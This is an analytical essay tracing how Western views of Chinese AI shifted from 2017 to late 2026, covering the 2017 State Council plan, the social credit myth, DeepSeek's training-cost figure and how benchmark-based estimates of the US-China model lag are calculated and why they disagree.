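The most common Western view of Chinese AI was an overestimate from 2017 to about 2021, turned skeptical in 2023, and had to change again in January 2025. Assessments of Chinese AI cover a much shorter period than assessments of Chinese weapons, but far less of the evidence is secret. The Chinese government published its AI plan and most of the relevant regulations, and many developers released their models, so anyone can check whether a claim was wrong when it was made or only became wrong later.

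### Reading the 2017 plan

China's State Council, its cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 20, 2017. Sixteen months earlier, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Two professors who advised on the plan called AlphaGo's win a "Sputnik moment", according to Ding (2018) in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. DigiChina published an English version of the plan, *Full Translation* (2017), within two weeks. The table compares the plan's targets with the summary that Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, gave at a conference in November 2017.

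| Year | Target in the plan | Output of the core AI industry | Schmidt's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | China keeps pace with the advanced countries overall | Over 150 billion yuan | China will have caught up |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | China will be better than the US |
| 2030 | China leads in theory, technology and applications and is the main center of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | China will dominate the AI industries |

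Schmidt's first and last lines loosely match what the State Council promised. The middle one is wrong, because the council promised leadership in only some technologies by 2025. That was a fairly modest promise, since it believed China already led in speech and image recognition.

Military Times' *China on path to eclipse US with AI, warns Google head* (2017) shows that Schmidt was describing the plan when he listed these dates, but Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented them in its headline as his own forecast. The two outlets also differ on his actual forecast. Military Times reported that he expected China to reach parity within five years, while Defense One quoted him as assuming that the American lead would last another five years and that China would then catch up extremely quickly. The second version has held up well. When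 OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five years after the speech, no Chinese company had anything close to it, and the gap then narrowed fast. A month after the speech, CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) contained the same misreading, stating that China had announced it would lead the world in AI by 2025.

The State Council's 2017 AI plan itself listed what China lacked, including major original results in theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and enough skilled researchers. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, an analysis published with their translation of the plan, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) gave a mixed assessment. Rogier Creemers compared the plan to a list for Santa Claus, with little on how China would achieve its aims beyond spending money. But the translators expected the government to commit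 real resources, and one of them, Elsa Kania, thought China might eventually surpass the United States.

To measure the gap, Ding estimated each country's share of the world total in four drivers of AI development (hardware, data, research and the commercial sector). China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33. Ding called this a first attempt and warned against trusting the exact numbers, but with about half the American score, China was not the leader. His correction had little immediate effect. In July 2019, *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) still described it as conventional wisdom that China was close to leading the world.

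### The data advantage

Part of the reason was a theory that China's data gave it an advantage. The systems that made money in the late 2010s, such as shopping recommendations and face recognition, learned from examples, and more examples usually made them more accurate. China had 1.4 billion people who used smartphones for much of their shopping, travel and payments. The State Council had named massive data resources as part of China's unique advantage.

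Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former president of Google China, gave the best-known version of the argument. In Fortune's *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race* (2018), he said that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, in which countries compete to apply known methods quickly. He called China the Saudi Arabia of data. He thought it could pass the United States in as little as two years, according to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*.

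In *Much Ado About Data* (MacroPolo, 2019), Matt Sheehan objected that countries' data cannot be compared by quantity alone. He likened data to labor, whose value to an economy depends on workers' skills and mobility as well as their number, and compared China and the United States on five measures. China's lead in quantity was partly an illusion, since WeChat had 1.1 billion users, most of them Chinese, and Facebook had 2.3 billion around the world. American data were more accurate, better organized and more diverse. China was ahead on depth, because its apps recorded more of each person's offline life, and on access to data from public places, because the government gave companies footage from street cameras.

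Data collected for one purpose also may not help with another. Restaurant orders, for example, do not help train a drone to recognize tanks. *Messier than Oil*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concluded that what matters is how much data a country has cleaned, labeled and prepared for a particular task, and that commercial data would give China little advantage on the battlefield. In Ding's index, data was the only driver on which China led, and it would have needed more than four times the weight of each of the other drivers to bring China level with the United States.

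So Lee's claim about sheer quantity was wrong when he made it, but the claim about depth was sound. His larger assumption, that the age of discovery was over, later proved wrong as language models kept improving through new methods and much more compute. These models also learn mainly from web pages, books and computer code, much of it in English and available to any company that can collect it. Sheehan had foreseen part of this in 2019, though he had a different cause in mind. He noted that systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, could make user data less valuable and chips and researchers more so.

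### The social credit score

Many people in the West also came to believe that an AI system was giving every Chinese citizen a score for good behavior. China's State Council had issued an outline in 2014 for building a "social credit system" by 2020. In his speech *On the Administration's Policy toward China*, US Vice President Pence (2018) called it an "Orwellian system" for controlling nearly every part of human life. Fu, in *The Hurdle to Greater U.S.-China Understanding*, found many mainstream outlets reporting that by 2020 an algorithm would rank everyone in China on all their social behavior, including their friends and what they ate.

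Researchers who read the regulations found that the social credit system was much more mundane. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report from the Berlin think tank MERICS, found that a single score for individuals was never part of the plan. Agencies were building files on whether companies and people obeyed existing laws. Companies were the main target, and individuals mostly appeared in the files because of unpaid debts. Courts and regulators put serious offenders on public blacklists, and other agencies could then add penalties. The system was the least digitized of China's technology-driven monitoring programs. For various blacklists, agencies effectively shared only 10 to 25 percent of the records with the central databases. MERICS found that using AI was a distant goal.

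The myth had several real sources. Brookings' *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real* points to a translation error: the Chinese term for credit reporting was often translated as "credit scoring." Sesame Credit, a commercial rating linked to the internet company Alibaba, did give people scores. One of its executives said that someone who bought diapers would seem more trustworthy than someone who played computer games all day. DigiChina's *China's 'Social Credit System' Isn't What It Sometimes Seems* explains that Sesame later denied using purchases in this way and that a low score brought no official punishment.

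Some cities did score their residents. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford summary of research by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, counts local systems in 19 of about 330 cities. In the city of one million they studied, every adult started with 1,000 points, and 389 rules added to or subtracted from the total. Residents lost 50 points for hitting a family member and could regain them with 300 hours of volunteering. People in the lowest class faced police monitoring. Much of the information came from neighborhood and village staff who reported what they saw. MERICS wrote that cities had dropped their points schemes or made them voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with the fieldwork in this city, which continued until 2022.

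The belief in a national AI score was wrong in 2018 and is still wrong. In January 2026 NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* listed the national law on social credit as not yet enacted, and the unified evaluation that the State Council planned in April 2026 covers enterprises, according to the law firm CMS. People who believed in the score overrated the state's technical ability. The MERICS analyst Vincent Brussee thinks the error also drew attention away from more invasive programs, and in *China's digital paradox* he mentions Project Sharp Eyes, which aims to cover key public spaces with cameras. He suspects that the myth also inspired the European Commission's proposal to ban AI-based social scoring by public authorities. The correction can go too far. A headline that the score "isn't real" is true of the country as a whole but not of the city Liu and Rona-Tas studied.

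### WuDao 2.0

On June 1, 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) announced WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion, and Google's Switch Transformer had held the record with 1.6 trillion. Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, reported that the academy had "toppled" OpenAI on this measure. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* went further, saying the model seemed able to do everything GPT-3 could do and more. In July, Forbes ran an article about "bigger, stronger, faster" AI from China.

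Comparing parameter counts had some logic, because GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor and was much more capable. But OpenAI had also increased the training data and compute, and a model gains little from more parameters unless those grow too. WuDao 2.0 also had a different design. GPT-3 uses all its parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word), while WuDao 2.0 was a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many smaller networks and sends each token to only a few of them.

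DeepSeek-V3, a later model, has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion per token, according to Turing Post's *Which Chinese LLM Is Best in 2026?*. If WuDao 2.0 had activated the same share, about 5.5%, it would have used roughly 97 billion parameters at a time, fewer than GPT-3. The real share may have been different, and the academy published no paper that would settle it. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) added in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that the way researchers posed questions to the model had made some of its results look better than they were.

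Reporters could have known most of this in June 2021, since Google had explained the design of its own record-holding model that January. They could also see that outsiders had no public way to test the Chinese model. Ding observed that nobody was talking about it two years later.

### The skeptics of 2023

After ChatGPT appeared, some American executives and politicians argued that regulating AI would hand the lead to China. Jenny Xiao, Jeffrey Ding and Helen Toner, a CSET researcher who then sat on OpenAI's board, replied in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023 that this fear rested on an inflated picture of Chinese AI. Chinese researchers had told them that their country's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Baidu had launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with prerecorded demonstrations, and early users found that it made mistakes in simple arithmetic and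 translation. Of the Chinese models whose chips the three could identify, 17 relied on Nvidia's and three used Chinese ones.

They also thought Chinese developers depended too much on copying, and compared China to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream, who would slow down if the leader did. Censorship made developers' work harder, because a chatbot can say almost anything. One Chinese executive joked that the country's models could not even count to ten, since eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Draft rules from April 2023 would have required developers to verify the accuracy of their training data.

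Much of the evidence came from *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), a review of 26 Chinese models. Ding gave two further reasons why Chinese laboratories had taken so long to match GPT-3. The big Chinese companies expected their laboratories to meet commercial targets, which left less room for open-ended research than OpenAI had. He had also seen no Chinese paper on training a language model with human feedback, the technique that had helped turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT. He cautioned that the review stopped at 2022 and might have missed something.

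Others took China's lag as a sign that it would not catch up. The Diplomat's *China Isn't Losing Sleep Over ChatGPT* argued that China had little hope of overtaking the United States in generative AI and did not much want to. Its evidence was that Chinese publications on language models had fallen in 2022, that Beijing had responded mildly to export controls, and that an economy centered on manufacturing had less use for chatbots.

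The skeptics were right about the models of 2023. Ernie Bot was weak, and that year's Chinese chatbots remained clearly behind GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. It would be unfair to judge the estimate of a two- or three-year lag against the models of 2025, because it described the gap at the time, and Toner and her coauthors allowed that Chinese AI might yet turn a corner.

Their explanations held up less well because they made a temporary lag look structural. Ding said in June 2023 that Chinese companies lacked the open-source techniques that help a technology spread. By August, Meta had released its Llama 2 model for others to build on, and Alibaba had begun releasing its own Qwen models. In July, Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he ran. DeepSeek's researchers did not have to meet the commercial targets Ding had described, so Ding's diagnosis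 was reasonable but did not apply to the company that mattered most. The Diplomat's argument was weaker even at the time, because it used publications from before ChatGPT to predict the response to ChatGPT and judged private companies' ambitions largely by their government's subsidies.

### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, on December 26, 2024, and R1, which works through problems step by step before answering, on January 20, 2025. On several mathematics and coding benchmarks, R1 roughly matched o1, a model of the same kind that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. R1 was also open-weight. DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart, and on January 27 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for a company.

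Investors were reacting partly to widespread reports that DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6 million, while American companies were spending hundreds of millions. If the reports were true, the industry might need far fewer of Nvidia's chips than investors had assumed.

The number came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, and the calculation behind it is short. The final training run used 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip per hour:

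2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5,576,000

With 2,048 chips, that is about 57 days. In the same passage, DeepSeek's engineers wrote that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. A laboratory typically does many smaller training runs, some of which fail, before it knows how to do the final one. The figure also excluded salaries and the price of the chips. It covered V3, although many reports applied it to R1.

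SemiAnalysis estimated soon afterward that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times as much. The servers also did other work, so that isn't the cost of V3 either. The fair comparison is with one American training run. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He had a commercial interest in playing down DeepSeek's achievement and was arguing for tighter export controls. But if his figure is right, V3 was several times cheaper to train than a strong American model, an impressive saving but far from the hundredfold one many people imagined. The confusion returned in September 2025, when DeepSeek disclosed that R1's additional training had cost $294,000 and some headlines reported this as the cost of the whole model, leaving out the cost of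 V3.

People drew opposite policy conclusions from the same DeepSeek release. The Internet Governance Project, an academic group, called it the clearest failure yet of the attempt to hold China back with export controls. The group quoted the security specialist Dmitri Alperovitch, who argued instead that DeepSeek could not have trained its model without smuggled Nvidia chips and weaker ones that Washington had allowed China to buy until 2023. OpenAI was investigating whether DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. The low cost of the training run could not settle the dispute, because DeepSeek's published figures covered the computing used in the last run, not where the company had obtained all its chips or ideas.

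The mistake about cost was avoidable, because DeepSeek had published what its cost figure excluded a month before the panic. The surprise about capability was partly avoidable too. V3 had been public for nearly four weeks when R1 came out, and DeepSeek had previewed its reasoning model in November. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a 2026 essay in American Affairs, argues that commentators overstated DeepSeek's technical advances but that their shock revealed real complacency. This seems fair, since views of its capability were overdue for revision, though views of its cost shifted much too far.

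### Did anyone change their mind?

Several of the most prominent people hardly changed their views during these swings. Ding argued in 2018, 2019 and 2023 that Americans overrated Chinese AI. Schmidt warned about China in 2017 and again in 2021, when he said regulation was not slowing it down. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, called the American position precarious in May 2023 and wrote to President Trump in January 2025 about how to win an AI war. Events changed which side seemed more convincing, and journalists and politicians listened to that side. A swing in public opinion is therefore weak evidence that individual analysts overcorrected.

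Opinion about how well China puts AI to use has also gone back and forth. Lee thought in 2018 that implementation was China's strength. In September 2023 Ding told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Americans overestimated how well China implemented AI, as Delaney reported in *China's adoption of AI isn't as great as Washington fears*. Ding cited China's slow adoption of cloud computing and industrial software. He had also counted about 100 Chinese universities with at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, compared with about 400 in the United States. The China Leadership Monitor, an online journal, criticized Schmidt and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison for judging China by its research and paying too little attention to whether businesses could use the results.

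By 2026 an American Affairs essay was warning that Americans underrate China's drive to spread AI through its economy. It cited a government plan to integrate AI into six key areas, with targets of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Schmidt's audience took similar targets for predictions in 2017, and the essay itself cautions against taking such documents at face value. Ding's figures measure actual adoption, but of older technologies, and they are more than three years old.

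## Why do estimates of the gap between US and Chinese models disagree?

In spring 2026, two estimates seemed to disagree about whether Chinese models were nearly tied with American ones or well behind them, even though anyone can test an open-weight model. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). About two weeks later, on May 1, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier.

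### Votes and tests

The 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and the leading Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0, was about 40 points behind.

Expressing the gap as a percentage of such a rating means little, because ratings have no natural zero and only the differences between them matter. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, its predictions about votes would stay the same, but the gap would become 8%. On the chess scale, a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning, so a lead of 40 points means voters should prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

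The AI Index figures can also be roughly converted into months. In February 2025 DeepSeek's R1 had 1,400 points and trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4%, which puts o1 at about 1,406. The American rating therefore rose by about 97 points in 13 months, and at that pace a 40-point gap is a little over five months. This conversion is crude, since it uses only two dates and assumes that Arena's ratings are comparable over time. But it suggests that the estimates disagree mostly because they use different units, and that the remaining disagreement is between roughly five months and eight.

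CAISI's nine benchmarks score models on checkable answers instead of votes. The table compares V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the test.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 79% | 74% |
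| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

V4 Pro trailed by an average of 4 percentage points on the first six benchmarks and by 35 on the last three. (CAISI estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks.) DeepSeek's technical report included none of the last three. Two of them, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, are held-out benchmarks, meaning their questions are not public, so developers cannot train on them.

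Arena's visitors mostly ask everyday questions, and when both answers are right, they can only vote on style. The first six benchmarks in the table have a similar weakness, since a test can't show which model is better when both get nearly every question right.

### From test scores to months

CAISI combined the nine results with a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has a capability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

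p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

When capability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. CAISI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from the record of which models solved which tasks, so it can place models that took different tests on one scale. It prints the result in points like those in chess, where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points:

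10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. The difference in their success rates depends on how hard the task is.

| V4 Pro solves the task | Its odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5 solves the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.11 | 1.6 | 61% of the time |
| 50% of the time | 1 | 14 | 93% of the time |
| 90% of the time | 9 | 127 | 99% of the time |

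The same lead produces a gap of 51 percentage points on a hard task and 9 on an easy one. The table covers single tasks, but a whole benchmark also includes tasks that both models always solve or always fail, which brings their average scores closer together. As a result, none of CAISI's nine benchmarks shows a gap as wide as 50% versus 93%.

To convert points into months, CAISI identified the American model that V4 Pro most resembled. This was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a little over eight months before V4 Pro came out.

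CAISI's estimate depends a good deal on its choice to weight five fields equally, although mathematics had three benchmarks and hacking and abstract reasoning had one each. Under that rule, the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did worst get half of the total weight. They would get a third if all nine benchmarks counted equally.

### What "months behind" can mean

Most published lags, including CAISI's, measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes a forward-looking lag, which forecasts how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. The two lags agree only if both sides improve at the same pace. If the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower 10, a 7-point gap is a backward-looking lag of six months (7 ÷ 14 of a year) and a forward-looking lag of more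 than eight (7 ÷ 10).

Researchers also commonly measure a backward-looking lag in two ways. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese score usually falls between the scores of two American models. The nearest-model method counts the time from each of those two models' releases to the Chinese model's release, which gives a low and a high estimate. The trend-line method fits a line through each country's best models and measures the distance between the lines. This smooths out lucky release dates, but it also hides a real break in the trend until several more models fit the new pattern.

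Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has the longest consistent record of the gap. Its Epoch Capabilities Index also uses item response theory. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap has varied so much that most estimates of it, high or low, have been right at some point.

Estimates of the lag can differ even when they use the same scores. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had lagged closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. But it estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months.

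### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet, almost twice the size of V4 Pro. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* based its claim mainly on Arena, where K3 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, or building the parts of websites that users see.

Moonshot made a more modest claim, saying in its announcement that K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Kimi K3*. The company published 35 benchmark results. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or multi-step work with software tools, and none tested hacking, biology or the handling of very long documents.

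Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked K3 third on its Intelligence Index. scaling01 then calculated K3's lag in several ways within days of the release.

| Scores and method | Lag of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Epoch index (preliminary score), nearest models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
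| Epoch index (preliminary score), trend lines | 6.1 months |
| Epoch index, forward-looking | about 11 months |

The last row is a forecast of how long Chinese models will take to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, counting from its launch in April 2026. The other rows differ mostly because the two indices use different mixes of tests. Artificial Analysis gives more than half the weight in its index to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are K3's strengths. Epoch's index draws on a wider range of tests, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

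By September 1, Epoch AI had given K3 a fuller score of 157.3. This falls between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, the same two American models as in the table, so the nearest-model lag is unchanged. But Epoch's 90% confidence interval for K3 is wide, from 154.7 to 159.7. If we treat the American scores as exact, the lag is three or four months at the top of that interval and seven or eight months at the bottom.

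Estimates of the gap depend as much on their date as on their method. On July 15 the best Chinese model on Epoch's index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at a level American models had reached seven to eight months earlier. K3's release cut that lag by about three months overnight. thezvi observed that China looks one day further behind each day without a Chinese release, then seems to catch up when a new model arrives, and listed ten releases between R1 and K3 that could have set off a similar alarm. The gap makes news when a Chinese model is released, which is also when it is smallest, so headlines tend to overrate China. Axios presented K3 as a collapse of the gap, although it was close to the existing Chinese trend and therefore predictable.

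A week after the Axios story, the British and American government testers published their joint assessment of K3's hacking skills. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives models 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far they get toward a working attack. K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target machine, while the American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen 2026, South China Morning Post) also covered these results.

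That headline and the one in Axios can both be accurate about the tests they cite, because K3 was excellent at building web pages and weak at attacking browsers. But UK AISI and CAISI based K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone, while other models had taken more tests, so K3's score has a larger margin of error. In the joint assessment's other test, a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models had done so in six or seven.

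### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the figures for December 2026

Chinese developers released several models after K3, but by September 1 none had beaten it on Epoch's index, while American companies had released a string of new models. The column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that many people in China asked during this lull whether Chinese models were finished. Chinese opinion evidently swings with release dates too. The column also says that K3 cut the lag to about four months from more than a year, which is much longer than American estimates that spring.

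Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of three other American models at 53, including GPT-6 Astra. According to Artificial Analysis, the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one would shrink from 12 points to 3 once Moonshot released the weights. The headline of *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) also referred to allegations about paid influencers.

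Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gave K3.1 Pro 46 to 47 points on the same index, 11 to 12 behind the leading closed models. A finished model does not get worse, so Artificial Analysis must have changed its tests or scoring. It had apparently done so before October as well, since K3 scored 57 in July and its stronger successor only 55. Anyone who compares scores from different months without checking for such changes will see a decline that never happened. Newer American models probably also widened the gap.

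Testers have to replace benchmarks as models improve. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis study by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), argues that every benchmark suits a particular era and that one fixed set gives a misleading history of the gap. Old tests hide differences between strong models, and new ones give weak models scores near zero. Item response theory helps because it can link two sets of tests, as long as some models have taken both.

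*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent estimates, calculated on December 3, of how long open-weight models had taken to match earlier closed ones. K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open model, was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A Tom's Hardware headline, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, gives a similar estimate by Mozilla.

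### What makes Chinese models look closer than they are

Developers choose which results to publish. The results DeepSeek chose for V4 Pro implied a lag of two months, and Moonshot's 35 benchmarks for K3 left out several fields in which the model was weak. American companies also publish flattering results, and their models set the frontier, so the effect on the measured gap depends on which side's results are more flattering.

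Companies may also tune their models to public tests by training on the questions or close imitations of them. CAISI's results on two software benchmarks are weak evidence of this. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 on the private PortBench. The smaller gap isn't a ceiling effect, since neither model scored above 81% on the public test. But the two benchmarks involve different kinds of work, and V4 Pro may just be better at fixing bugs than at rewriting whole programs.

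Kimi K3 also did very well on at least one private test. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 scored 1,543 on AA-Briefcase, second only to Fable 5's 1,574. AA-Briefcase is a set of office tasks that has never been public, so tuning to public questions cannot have produced that result. thezvi still expected K3 to do somewhat worse in real use than on benchmarks, because benchmarks tend to measure short, well-defined tasks.

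Effort settings may also explain some of the disagreement. Users can let many models think for longer before answering, which usually raises scores and costs more. Moonshot ran all of K3's benchmarks at maximum effort, and thezvi thought it used far more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in similar tests. But on its main index, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured $0.94 per task for K3, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8, so K3 did not reach third place by spending more than its rivals. On AA-Briefcase, K3 did cost more than Opus 4.8, and it averaged nearly an hour per task. CAISI largely avoided this problem in its comparison by running every model at or near its highest setting and limiting the tokens each could use on the longer tasks.

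Public comparisons also leave out models that American companies have not released. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before its launch. scaling01 argued that American labs do more safety testing before release, which could add another month to the true lead. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, and outsiders know even less about those. But thezvi thinks DeepSeek, at least, has rushed models out as soon as they were usable. If Chinese developers generally do this, comparing release dates makes China look closer than it is, probably by weeks rather than many months.

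### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Axios reported that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of training on millions of exchanges with American models. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to improve K3.

Moonshot denies that K3 is a distilled copy. According to 佘, the company attributes the gains to original changes to the model's architecture, including a new way of handling long inputs and a new system for deciding which parts of the network to activate. Those changes make pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, more efficient. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, too late to affect pretraining much, but it could still have influenced post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and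 solve problems. The accusation and the reply are therefore partly about different stages of training. thezvi thinks K3 is closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining, which fits both accounts.

K3's weakness at hacking may be further evidence. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of them. The Decoder suggested this as a reason K3 matches American models on general tests but falls far short on exploits. The explanation is plausible but untested, and open-weight models may instead be worse at reasoning through long, complicated problems.

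A distilled model's benchmark scores still reflect what it can do, so distillation matters more for forecasts. If Chinese developers depend on the outputs of American models, they can follow closely but would find it hard to take the lead, and their lag should grow when American companies restrict access. 佘 treats K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, because it improved on K3 after Anthropic and others had tightened their defenses. This is weak evidence, because K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as K3 with much more post-training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and nobody outside Moonshot knows what data that training used.

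### What makes them look further behind

Some practices exaggerate the American lead. The British and American testers switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure the most those models could do. The public versions refuse many of the same requests, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Customers would therefore find a smaller gap in usable hacking ability between the public products than 32.2% against 76.2%.

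A developer can also weaken a model's skill on purpose. According to Maier, Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights. Hacking tests of the released model will therefore understate what Moonshot knows how to build.

The most common charge is that the tester is biased. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." A department that promotes this message has an obvious reason to prefer a large gap.

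CAISI committed to its benchmarks before testing, so it could not have run many and reported only those on which Chinese models did badly. Its choice of benchmarks could still have been biased, however. Two of the three benchmarks with the widest gaps, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, are CAISI's own, and outsiders cannot rerun PortBench because it is private. CAISI also decided how to weight the five fields.

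That reply is weakened by other results similar to CAISI's. V4 Pro trailed by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark built by an independent foundation, and by about as much on CAISI's own benchmarks. Epoch AI, a private group with a different mix of tests, scored V4 Pro at 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150, which is a lag of at least 8.5 months by the nearest-model method. If 8.5 months is taken as the outcome, the signed error is about −0.06 for CAISI's estimate of eight months and about −1.4 for DeepSeek's implied two months. Epoch's figure is also uncertain, but it is much closer to CAISI's than to DeepSeek's.

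CAISI has also published results that favor Chinese models. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's best model cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the American reference model on five of seven benchmarks. It reported that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on a mathematics competition, ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%. Lutnick's summary of the 2025 evaluation was more one-sided than the scores CAISI has published.

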